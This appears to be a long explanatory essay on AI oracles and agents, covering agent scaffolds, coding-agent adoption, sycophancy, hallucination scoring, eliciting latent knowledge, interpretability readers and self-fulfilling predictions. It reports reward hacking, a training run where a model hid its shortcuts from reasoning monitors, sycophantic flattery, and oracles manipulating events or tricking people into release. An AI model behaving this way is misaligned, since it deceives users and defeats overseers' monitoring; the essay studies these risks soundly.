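Gwern next argues that agents learn better because they can choose their own data and decide how much computation to spend on it. Suppose a program must find the pass mark of an exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, by learning whether students with particular scores passed. If it receives students at random, it needs about a thousand to locate the mark to within a point. If it can choose which score to ask about, each reply can halve the remaining range, so ten replies are enough, since 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. The same reasoning favours letting a scientific system choose its own experiments.

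However, many of the "actions" in this argument take place inside the machine. A network that chooses which parts of a text to focus on, or how long to work on a problem, is acting in Gwern's sense, and an oracle can do all of that without acting on the outside world. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. The finished program can still display a move for a person to play. Developers can therefore use trial and error in training and sell a product that only answers, although the training may make the product more goal-directed.

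A product can look like a tool to its users while its developers reward it for what the users do. YouTube's recommendation system, for example, only suggests videos. Gwern reports that when engineers stopped having it predict the next video and instead rewarded it for the longer-term effects of its suggestions, they got their biggest improvement from a single launch in two years. One of them said the system could now lead users "toward a different state". Gwern suspects that Google Maps is also a "secret agent", since Google presumably adjusts it to increase use and revenue, and its directions change the traffic it reports on.

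The economic argument is simpler. Suppose a job takes two hours, one for the machine's work and one for a person to review it. If *h* is the share of the time that review takes, and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

With *h* = ½, a machine ten times faster makes the whole job about 1.8 times faster, at 66 minutes. An infinitely fast machine would make it twice as fast, at 60 minutes, and no progress in AI can improve on that while the review stays as it is. At 66 minutes, the review takes 91% of the time, so the owner has a much stronger motive to remove the reviewer than before the machine improved. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, where a competitor without the delay takes the profit.

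The calculation assumes that speed matters most and that the reviewer adds little. If an hour's review costs $100 and catches a serious mistake in one job out of 200, it pays for itself whenever such a mistake would cost more than $20,000. Review may not be worth it for a small change to a website, but it obviously is for a new drug. Drexler similarly distinguished tactical decisions from strategic ones. A missile defence system has no time to consult anyone, but a country revises its nuclear strategy over years. An AI that could make excellent strategic decisions could instead offer the country's leaders excellent options. He expected senior people to keep authority over strategic decisions.

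Reviewers can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, human judgement improved play at first. Around 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A reviewer is worth the delay only while they can still tell good answers from bad ones.

### How a loop turns an answerer into an agent

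The choice between an answerer and an agent would matter more if it were hard to reverse. In an email exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky imagined a two-line program that predicts the consequences of a hypothetical action and prints the prediction. Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program to it, such as one that repeatedly queries the oracle for what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends it.

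The scaffold around a modern language model is a master program of this kind, and its loop needs only a few lines:

```
notes = goal
repeat:
    step = ask(model, "What should be done next?", notes)
    if step == "finished": stop
    result = run(step)
    notes = notes + step + result
```

The model still only answers a question each time. Because the notes grow, it can see that a step has failed and suggest another, so the whole system keeps working toward the goal even if the model, on its own, would stop after one reply. Karnofsky's distinction comes down to the line that contains `run`. A programmer can turn the system into something close to his tool by changing that line:

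```
    result = run(step) if user_approves(step) else "refused"
```

Karnofsky wasn't worried about the master program. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless someone connects the car to it, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Companies have since built cars that plan a route and drive it. Connecting language models to systems that act has also turned out to be both easy and tempting.

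### What people chose

Developers first let question-answering systems act so that they could answer better. OpenAI's WebGPT, a research model from 2021, searched the web and followed links to find support for its answers. In March 2023 the company introduced plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use outside services such as travel sites, and it replaced them a year later with Custom GPTs. Anthropic released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer by viewing the screen and moving the pointer. OpenAI followed in early 2025 with Operator, which did much the same in a web browser, and with deep research, which reads many web pages before it writes a report.

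Coding agents left the clearest record, because many programmers store their work publicly on GitHub. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Romain Robbes and colleagues found traces of such agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects as of February 21, 2026. Most of that adoption happened between March and October 2025. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives 15% to 19% for mid-October. In *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues found that the rate among newer projects was more than twice that in their original sample. They included only projects that began after August 29, 2025 and had at least 100 commits, or saved changes, so the higher rate reflects new projects starting out with agents as well as growth over time.

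A project counts in these figures even if an agent touched it only a few times. Agents' share of the work was much smaller. In the projects that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) followed, commits attributed to AI rose from 1.6% of all commits, excluding routine automated ones, in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Some agents' work carries no label, so the true share was probably higher. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

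Gwern's forecast that people would prefer agents has therefore held up well in programming, the field with the best data. The kind of work may explain this as much as speed does. Programmers can test code automatically and undo a bad change, so mistakes often do little harm.

Human review also survived, but it comes after hours of an agent's work instead of after each action. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) describes a shift from people writing code with an agent's help to agents writing code that people review. In 2025 agents made nearly a million GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. The agent acts freely on its own copy of the code and then displays the result, so Karnofsky's last step is still there.

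Anthropic first set up Claude Code to ask the user to approve every action, as in the modified loop above. Anthropic's study of how people use it, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users increasingly let it run without manual approval. Part of this change may come from people adjusting a setting they never liked. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that the longest sessions without human intervention passed 40 minutes, and that experienced users interrupted the agent more often. Many of them had evidently moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which avoids most of the delay in Gwern's calculation but works only if they notice the trouble in time.

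The other forecasts have a mixed record. Karnofsky was right that a very capable general system could exist that only answered questions, as ChatGPT did in 2022, and that programmers could keep the execute step separate. He was wrong to expect most people to leave that step out. Yudkowsky expected powerful thinking to require goals from the start, but language models gained broad abilities in pretraining, before most of their training toward goals. Drexler foresaw bounded products with people making the larger decisions, but a few general models now do the work he had divided among many specialised systems.

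The remaining answer-only use is harder to measure. Between 71% and 78% of the projects in the February 2026 sample showed no trace of a coding agent, but a programmer who asks a chatbot for advice and types in the solution leaves no trace either. Research agents are also hard to classify, because they search and read for many minutes but then produce a report that the user is free to ignore.

That arrangement is close to the tool Karnofsky described in 2012, which could take a few safe actions to collect data. It is usually the sensible choice for someone who mainly wants a true answer. The system may read and calculate, but it can't spend money or change anything outside its own workspace. It could compare possible treatments for a disease overnight, and a chemist could read the report in the morning before anyone decided whether to order one of the compounds.

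## Training a language model to say what is true

A chemist who reads an AI system's overnight report needs it to contain the system's best estimates, but ordinary training doesn't aim at that. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, and much of the later training rewards it for responses that people like.

### Imitation and approval

Pretraining rewards a narrow kind of honesty. Its score works like the tumour classifier's, so the model does best when its probabilities match the true frequency of words in documents. Suppose vitamin C does not prevent colds, but 80% of the web pages that discuss the question say it does. A model that predicts those pages perfectly gives the false claim a probability of 80%, and more training on the same pages won't lower it.

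Approval training has a different fault. Bengio writes that raters can be flattered or deceived, and that text telling people what they want to hear often scores better than true text. For example, a patient who feels better might ask whether to stop taking a drug. One reply congratulates the patient and agrees to stopping, while another warns of a relapse. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the first, training makes agreement more likely, although nobody set out to reward it. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

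Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. In the human judgements that developers use for training, they found that a response was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

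*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 newer models with people. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use that model again, which gives companies a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy. The comparison concerns personal conduct, where there is often no agreed right answer, so it doesn't measure how often a model would defer to a user on a matter of fact.

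### Why models guess

A model can also give false answers without trying to please anyone. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most of the tests developers compete on are scored this way, so a model that always guesses outranks an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it doesn't know.

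Now let a wrong answer cost 3 points. At confidence *p*, a guess is worth

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. A guess at 50% loses 1 point on average. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, the threshold is *c*/(1 + *c*), so a developer who wants answers only above 90% confidence should charge 9.

AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of guesses among the questions a model did not answer correctly.

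A rate of 59%, for example, would not mean that 59% of the model's answers were false. Suppose one model answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on 5 of the other 10, for a rate of 50%. Another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 60, for a rate of 10%. The second model gave more false answers despite its much lower rate, and it was right 87% of the time when it answered, against 95% for the first. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero, the best possible.

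The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, because they count as correct answers. It measures whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know, which matters a lot to a user who can't check the reply. It doesn't measure sycophancy, or whether the model adds a suitable warning to a doubtful answer.

### Rewarding an honest probability

A fixed threshold suits some users better than others. A chemist choosing between two cheap experiments would welcome a guess with a 60% chance of being right, while a doctor about to give an unusual dose would not. An oracle that states a probability lets each user decide whether to rely on the answer, provided that its training doesn't reward exaggerated confidence.

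Some scoring rules reward a model for exaggerating its confidence. Suppose a model is asked whether a drug works, and its score is the probability it stated if the drug works, or 1 minus that probability if it doesn't. If the model's actual estimate is 70%, its expected score is 0.58 when it reports 70%, but 0.70 when it reports 100%.

The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, removes this temptation. If the model reports *r*, it earns 1 − (1 − *r*)² when the drug works and 1 − *r*² when it doesn't. If its real estimate is *p*, its expected score is

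1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *r* = *p*. When *p* is 70%, an honest report scores 0.79 on average, while a report of 100% scores 0.70 and a report of 50% scores 0.75. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when honest reporting gives the best average score. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it is much harsher because a model loses infinitely many points if it gives zero probability to something that then happens.

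A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but doesn't tell anyone which days are more likely to be wet. The quadratic rule gives that forecaster an average score of 0.79. A second forecaster who correctly identifies which half of the days have a 5% chance of rain and which half have a 55% chance averages 0.85, so the rule rewards knowledge as well as honesty.

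But a claim can be scored only after somebody finds out what happened. A claim about five-year survival can't be scored for five years, and some claims can never be scored. Developers can train a model on questions with known answers and hope that it also answers the others honestly.

### A reporter that tells people what they would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* why a model trained to say what is true might not do so. In their main example, an AI learns to predict what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The video would look the same either way, but to predict video well in general, the AI may have to represent the theft internally. The problem is how to get the AI to report this latent knowledge.

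The obvious method is to train a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the right answers in cases they can check. A reporter could do well in this training by translating what the predictor has computed, or by predicting what a person watching the video would believe. These two approaches give the same answers whenever the person is right, so the cases people can check can't distinguish between them.

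Mistakes in the training answers make this problem worse. Suppose a trick fools the human labellers in 10 cases out of 1,000. The translating reporter scores 990, because its true answers in those 10 are marked wrong. The reporter that imitates human belief scores 1,000, so training favours it. Christiano and his co-authors considered a series of possible remedies and described a way each might fail.

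In medicine, the equivalent of the screen would be a drug that hides tumours from a scanner without shrinking them. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) similarly warn in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that someone who plans by always picking the action with the best predicted camera footage may end up with people who only look happy on camera.

Researchers have tried to do without human answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched a model's internal activity for a pattern that behaves like truth by giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. Their method was 4% more accurate on average than asking the model directly. But other patterns do this too. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed that the method could pick out the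 opinion of a character mentioned in the text instead of the model's knowledge.

Others have tried to reward honesty separately. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 Thinking follow its answer with a report on whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for this confession depended only on its honesty and didn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model lost nothing by admitting a fault. Its confessions became modestly more honest with training. This is a sensible way to stop punishing candour, but a judge still has to decide whether a confession is honest, and the model can escape a penalty for omitting a fault that the judge can't recognise. Debate, in which models expose one another's errors, is meant to help judges recognise such faults.

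### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers could read the chain of thought a model writes before answering and penalize anything dishonest, but an accident at Google showed how this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting the reward without doing the work, for example by writing code that passes a test but doesn't solve the problem.

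The model failed to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. A developer who searched only the reasoning would have seen a great improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

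If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number it left out would have risen from about 11 to 46.

The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But in a comparable Google run, whatever assigned the penalty could no longer see the reasoning, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the mentions to fall. Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers have a better chance of learning from reasoning they haven't penalised, though it may still be incomplete.

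### Turning internal activity into text

Besides the written reasoning, researchers can examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a text and producing a reply. One way is to train a second model to answer questions about these numbers. Karvonen and colleagues named such models activation oracles, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). To train one, researchers need activations whose content they already know, for instance because they wrote the instructions that the first model had just read. As with the reporter in the vault, they then have to trust the oracle on content they don't know.

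Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic found a way to train a reader without known answers, using two more copies of the model under study.

1. The researchers record an activation *h* from the original model.
2. One copy, the verbaliser, receives *h* and writes a short description of it.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Call its attempt *ĥ*.
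4. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² smaller.

A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse. The finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8 on reconstruction, where 0 is no better than always producing the average activation and 1 is perfect. A description can score well without being true or even readable. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal language.

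The descriptions do reveal something about how the model works. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the descriptions indicated that it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned the original and edited versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then stopped using "rabbit", most often ending the line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

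In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the replies.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test that was closer to what a user of an oracle would want. Researchers had given a model a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and an AI investigator had to work out the motive without the training data that had created it. The investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other tools for studying the model's inner workings. This is a large relative improvement, but the investigator still failed at least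 85% of the time.

Descriptions can also be false. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text, but false claims about the model's reasoning, which is what people want to know about, are much harder to catch. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check them by other means. The amount of computation is another obstacle, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens, or pieces of words, about each activation. At 300 tokens each, describing one activation for every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take 3 million tokens.

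Some tools for reading a model's activations take less computation. One of them, the Jacobian lens, measures how changes in the activations at one layer affect what comes later, averages this over many positions in many texts, and uses the result to list the concepts present at that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that mostly discards groups of activations that give noisy readings. It was better at finding intermediate steps that the model had used in its reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

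The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn internal activity into text, but in December 2026 Lindsey judged these tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, a reader's output can justify investigating an answer further, but it is weak grounds for trusting the answer. If developers rewarded a model for activations that look honest to a reader, they might also repeat Google's accident, this time in the model's internal activity.

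### Choosing what a predictor predicts

Hubinger and colleagues asked what people could do with a predictor if nobody ever solved the problem of latent knowledge. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole process by which documents get written, posted and collected for training. The model takes the words in a prompt as the camera's output so far, infers what sort of situation probably produced them, and predicts what comes next.

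Someone who wants a cure would avoid asking the model for one directly, since questions on the internet often get bad answers. They might instead give the model the title page of a review article by a careful research group, dated several years ahead, and let it write the article. To predict the article well, the model would have to work out what the group would have discovered. One of the paper's own examples conditions on a researcher starting a project and asks for the result a year later.

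The user can only specify what the model observes. They can supply a page that reports a successful trial, but they can't make it a condition that the trial succeeded, and the model may treat a fraud or a novel as the most likely source of such a page. The model also fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of telling a model that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. The model may infer that he moved back home to family if it has little information about him, or that there was an earthquake if it has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area.

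A predictor with no goals of its own can still produce text that serves someone else's goals, because it may be predicting what a salesman or another AI would write. The better the answers a user asks for, the more likely it is to be predicting an AI. Suppose it predicts that 1% of papers on some subject will come from an advanced AI, and that half of those will be brilliant, compared with one in 1,000 papers by people. Then 0.5% of all papers will be brilliant ones by the AI, and about 0.1% will be brilliant ones by people. If the user's prompt calls for a brilliant paper, the predictor should assign a probability of about 83% to an AI having written it. If it also predicts that such an AI would be manipulative, an accurate prediction will be a manipulative paper.

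The user can try to specify a human author, but a byline is only text, which anyone can fake. An early date would make a human author more likely, but the document would then lack the later knowledge that the user wanted. It is also unclear whether a model trained only on past documents can predict future ones well. Hubinger and colleagues expected the method to reach abilities slightly above human level. Such abilities were more attractive in 2023 than they are now that AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

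They still thought it was the safest known way to get such abilities from a language model. Prediction is a simple objective, so they judged that a network trained to predict was more likely to end up actually pursuing that objective than a network trained on a complicated one. They also listed other things the network might turn out to be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and an agent that only pretends to predict.

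Trial-and-error training after pretraining makes the premise shakier. Developers often include a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, with a strength β. If the pretrained model gave an answer probability *p* and the answer earns reward *R*, the best possible result of this training gives it a new probability proportional to

*p* × e<sup>*R*/β</sup>.

Suppose the pretrained model gives an unwelcome true answer 60% of the time and a pleasing false one 40% of the time, and raters give the pleasing answer one point more. Training raises the pleasing answer's share to 64% with a penalty strength of β = 1, and to 97% with β = 0.25. When the penalty is strong, the trained model can still count as predicting what people would write *given that raters will like it*, though that condition already favours flattery. As the penalty weakens, the answers depend less on what any author would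 have written.

Hubinger and colleagues said they were unsure whether a model trained on human approval still counted as a predictor. That doubt is stronger for the models Bengio describes, which are also rewarded for completing tasks. A user who prompts one of them with the title page of a careful review article can't assume it will predict the article. It may instead write whatever its later training rewarded, unless developers keep those rewards away from the predictor altogether, as LawZero proposes.

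## Asking for predictions that change what they predict

Even a predictor rewarded only for accuracy has a problem when people's reactions to its answers can change the outcome. Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle how likely a run on a certain bank is this week, and prints the answer. A high number can frighten depositors into starting the run, so the oracle can't determine the risk independently of what it reports.

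Long before anyone proposed an AI oracle, economists argued about whether a public forecast can be accurate when people react to it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the argument to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can make itself false. In 1954 Herbert Simon replied that a correct public forecast exists, provided that people's reactions change continuously with the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) gave the same reply in *The Predictability of Social Events*.

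Suppose the oracle is asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether there will be a bank run. Let *p* be the probability it announces, and *f*(*p*) the actual probability once people have heard the announcement. The actual probability can't be below 0% or above 100%, so as *p* rises from 0 to 1, *f*(*p*) starts at or above *p* and ends at or below it. If *f* has no jumps, the two must be equal somewhere. A value where *f*(*p*) = *p* is called a fixed point, and a forecast of that value is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after people have heard it and reacted. For forecasts made up of several numbers, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point under the same condition.

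Without this condition, there may be no correct announcement. Suppose the government guarantees all deposits whenever the announced risk is 50% or more, which cuts the actual risk to 10%. Below 50% it does nothing, and the actual risk is 80%. Any announcement of 50% or more is then too high, and any announcement below 50% is too low. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that there may be no correct public prediction even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

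Perdomo handles the jumps by letting the forecaster choose at random between announcements. In the example, the oracle could announce 49.9% in four weeks out of seven and 50% in the other three. Runs would then happen in (4 × 80% + 3 × 10%) / 7 = 50% of weeks, so the forecasts of about 50% would be right on average, although the risk in any single week would be either 80% or 10%. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can efficiently learn to make calibrated forecasts this way however people react.

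He also shows that calibrated forecasts can be useless. If a run always happened with exactly the probability the oracle announced, an oracle that announced 50% for every bank would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give even sound banks a 50% chance of a run.

### When several answers would be correct

The proof that a self-consistent forecast exists doesn't show that there is only one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank for which

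*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The announced and actual risks are equal when one of the brackets is zero, so 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct answers. An oracle can truthfully announce either 10% or 90%, but announcing 90% makes a run nine times as likely, so whoever or whatever chooses between the correct answers determines the bank's risk of a run.

A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the report has no effect on the outcome. The table gives the average score for the bank under the quadratic rule.

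| Announced risk | Actual risk after the announcement | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.919 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.910 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.760 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.910 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.946 |

The answer that scores highest is that a run is certain. That answer is slightly false, but giving it makes the disaster almost certain. Near-certain events are easier to predict, so an oracle that can affect events scores higher by making them nearly certain. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post, warns that attempts to make the world more predictable could be very dangerous even if they never lead to a correct prediction.

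The problem in the bank example is a general one. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring answer is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring answer as close to self-consistency as the designer likes, provided that people don't react too sharply to the prediction. These rules are impractical because the reward for accuracy varies enormously with the probability. A human forecaster might stand to earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee answers that close to self-consistency.

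How far an oracle could push events this way is uncertain. A forum post, *Predicting perverse donors*, suggests that a prediction could lead people to do things they would never otherwise have considered. Whether a pure predictor would find such predictions depends on how strongly self-fulfilling they are compared with ordinary ones, and on how well the machine can search for them. Pretraining on old documents gives a model no direct reward for changing events, because the documents already exist when it predicts them. The danger is greater if developers instead publish a model's forecasts, wait for the results and reward the model for its accuracy.

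### Retraining on the results

Ordinary prediction systems already face a mild form of this problem. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lender that predicts an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative when it influences its own target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that this can happen without anyone gaming the system.

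The usual remedy is to retrain the predictor on the new data. If the newspaper's oracle starts by announcing a 30% risk, runs will follow about 25% of the time. After retraining, it announces 25%, and runs follow about 20% of the time. Repeated retraining lowers the forecast toward 10%. If the oracle starts at 70%, retraining raises the forecast toward 90%. A forecast of 60% is also self-consistent, but it is a tipping point, and even the smallest error moves later forecasts away from it.

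Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a predictor stable if retraining would leave it unchanged. They proved that retraining converges to a stable predictor if the penalty for errors has a suitable shape and people's reactions aren't too sensitive to the predictor. Otherwise retraining may never settle. With the deposit guarantee, announcing a risk of 80% lowers it to 10% and announcing 10% raises it to 80%, so the forecasts alternate forever.

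Retraining of this kind treats the latest results as fixed while it adjusts the forecast, so it gives the predictor no reward for preferring one self-consistent answer to another. Oesterheld and colleagues think this could make it safer than training that rewards the predictor for its effect on the results. But the starting point still decides whether the bank's forecast ends up at 10% or 90%, so depositors could lose their savings without anyone intending it.

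Another approach is to make predictors compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum contest, in which one predictor's gain is another's loss. A predictor then gains no advantage from making a forecast that makes a run easier for all of them to predict.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle, designed to remove the motive to influence events altogether. They assumed a worst case in which the machine is an agent that seeks as much reward as possible, and at least one of its possible answers would trick people into releasing it, after which it could give itself the maximum reward.

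1. Someone asks about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit. The oracle writes an answer.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. The probability of erasure is small, say 1%.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system keeps a hidden copy, waits for the real figure and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

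An answer that tricks its readers earns nothing, because whenever there are readers the reward is already fixed at zero. To see which answer earns the most, let *F* be the company's profit, *o* the oracle's answer and *E* the event of an erasure. With a penalty equal to the squared error, the expected reward is

P(*E*) × 𝔼[−(*F* − *o*)² | *E*],

where 𝔼[… | *E*] means the average over cases in which an erasure happens. The oracle can't change P(*E*), because the random device sets it. The other factor splits into two parts:

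−Var(*F* | *E*) − (𝔼[*F* | *E*] − *o*)².

Var(*F* | *E*) measures how much the profit varies when there is an erasure. The oracle can't affect that either, since nobody reads the answer in those cases. It can only minimize the last term, by answering *o* = 𝔼[*F* | *E*], the expected profit if nobody reads the answer. The oracle has no advance information about whether an erasure will happen, so it gives the same answer when people do read it.

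Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with companies whose profits depend partly on what the oracle predicts. If people read the prediction, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. Take a company that would earn 6 if left alone. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, people read it, and the company earns

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

The self-consistent prediction *x* has to satisfy *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*, which gives 10.5. The oracle instead gave an answer that would have been exactly right if nobody had read it, but was 1.8 too low because people did.

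They then trained a small neural network on 26 such companies, with undisturbed profits from 0 to 25. It learned only from the erased answers. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on the answers people read did not. If the network has learned the undisturbed profits perfectly and people ask about each company equally often, the average squared error on the answers they read should be about 19, or a typical miss of a little over 4.

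Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the user wanted to know. A regulator deciding whether to rescue a bank wants to know the risk if nobody intervenes, and the counterfactual answer is close to that. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future dangers want the predictions to prove false because somebody acted on them. But an investor may want to know what a company will earn after everyone has read the forecast, and the counterfactual answer doesn't predict that.

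The design also limits what people can ask, because the automatic system must be able to score the answer without human help. If the question is whether a treatment will work, somebody has to give the treatment even when the answer is erased, or there will be no result to score. If the erased answer was a warning, nobody hears it. At an erasure rate of 1%, a network that needs 1,000 scored examples needs about 100,000 questions.

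Holtman's version avoids losing answers by only imagining the erasures. The oracle works out the best answer in a model of the world where its readers see a blank screen, then shows that answer to real readers. The oracle's records contain no blank screens to learn from, so Holtman suggests using past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them no more about the current one than a blank screen would. Without real erasures, though, nobody can directly check what happens when an answer goes unread.

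The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke is safe only if the machine's only aim is its reward for the current question. If training has given it some other aim, such as driving money toward a particular company, a reward of zero won't stop it from writing an answer that serves that aim. The random erasures would eventually expose it, since manipulative answers would tend to score badly. But at an erasure rate of 1%, people would read 99 answers on average before the first erasure. Testing the oracle beforehand on simulated companies would be wiser. A working oracle predicts 6 for the company in the example, and one that predicts 10.5 is taking its readers' reaction into account.

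### Drawing the incentives

Designers can easily overlook a route by which an answer could affect a reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a systematic way to look for such routes. The designer draws the system's decision, its reward and the relevant facts about the world, with an arrow from each cause to each effect. Any information that wouldn't help the system decide can be left out. If a chain of arrows still leads from a fact to the reward, the system may have an incentive to influence that fact; otherwise it has none.

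An ordinary oracle's answer affects the world because people read it, and the world affects the oracle's reward because the reward depends on whether the answer was right. The oracle therefore has both a reason to influence the world and a means of doing it. The random erasure always removes one of these two effects.

| Arrangement | Can the answer affect the world? | Does the reward depend on the world? |
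|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, people read the answer | Yes | No, it is always zero |
| Counterfactual oracle, erased answer | No | Yes |

The diagram also helps explain some of the design's rules. Suppose the newspaper responds to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question and printing its reply. The first oracle can anticipate this, so it will predict a week in which depositors have read a forecast after all. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. The same problem could arise by accident if another newspaper ran its own oracle.

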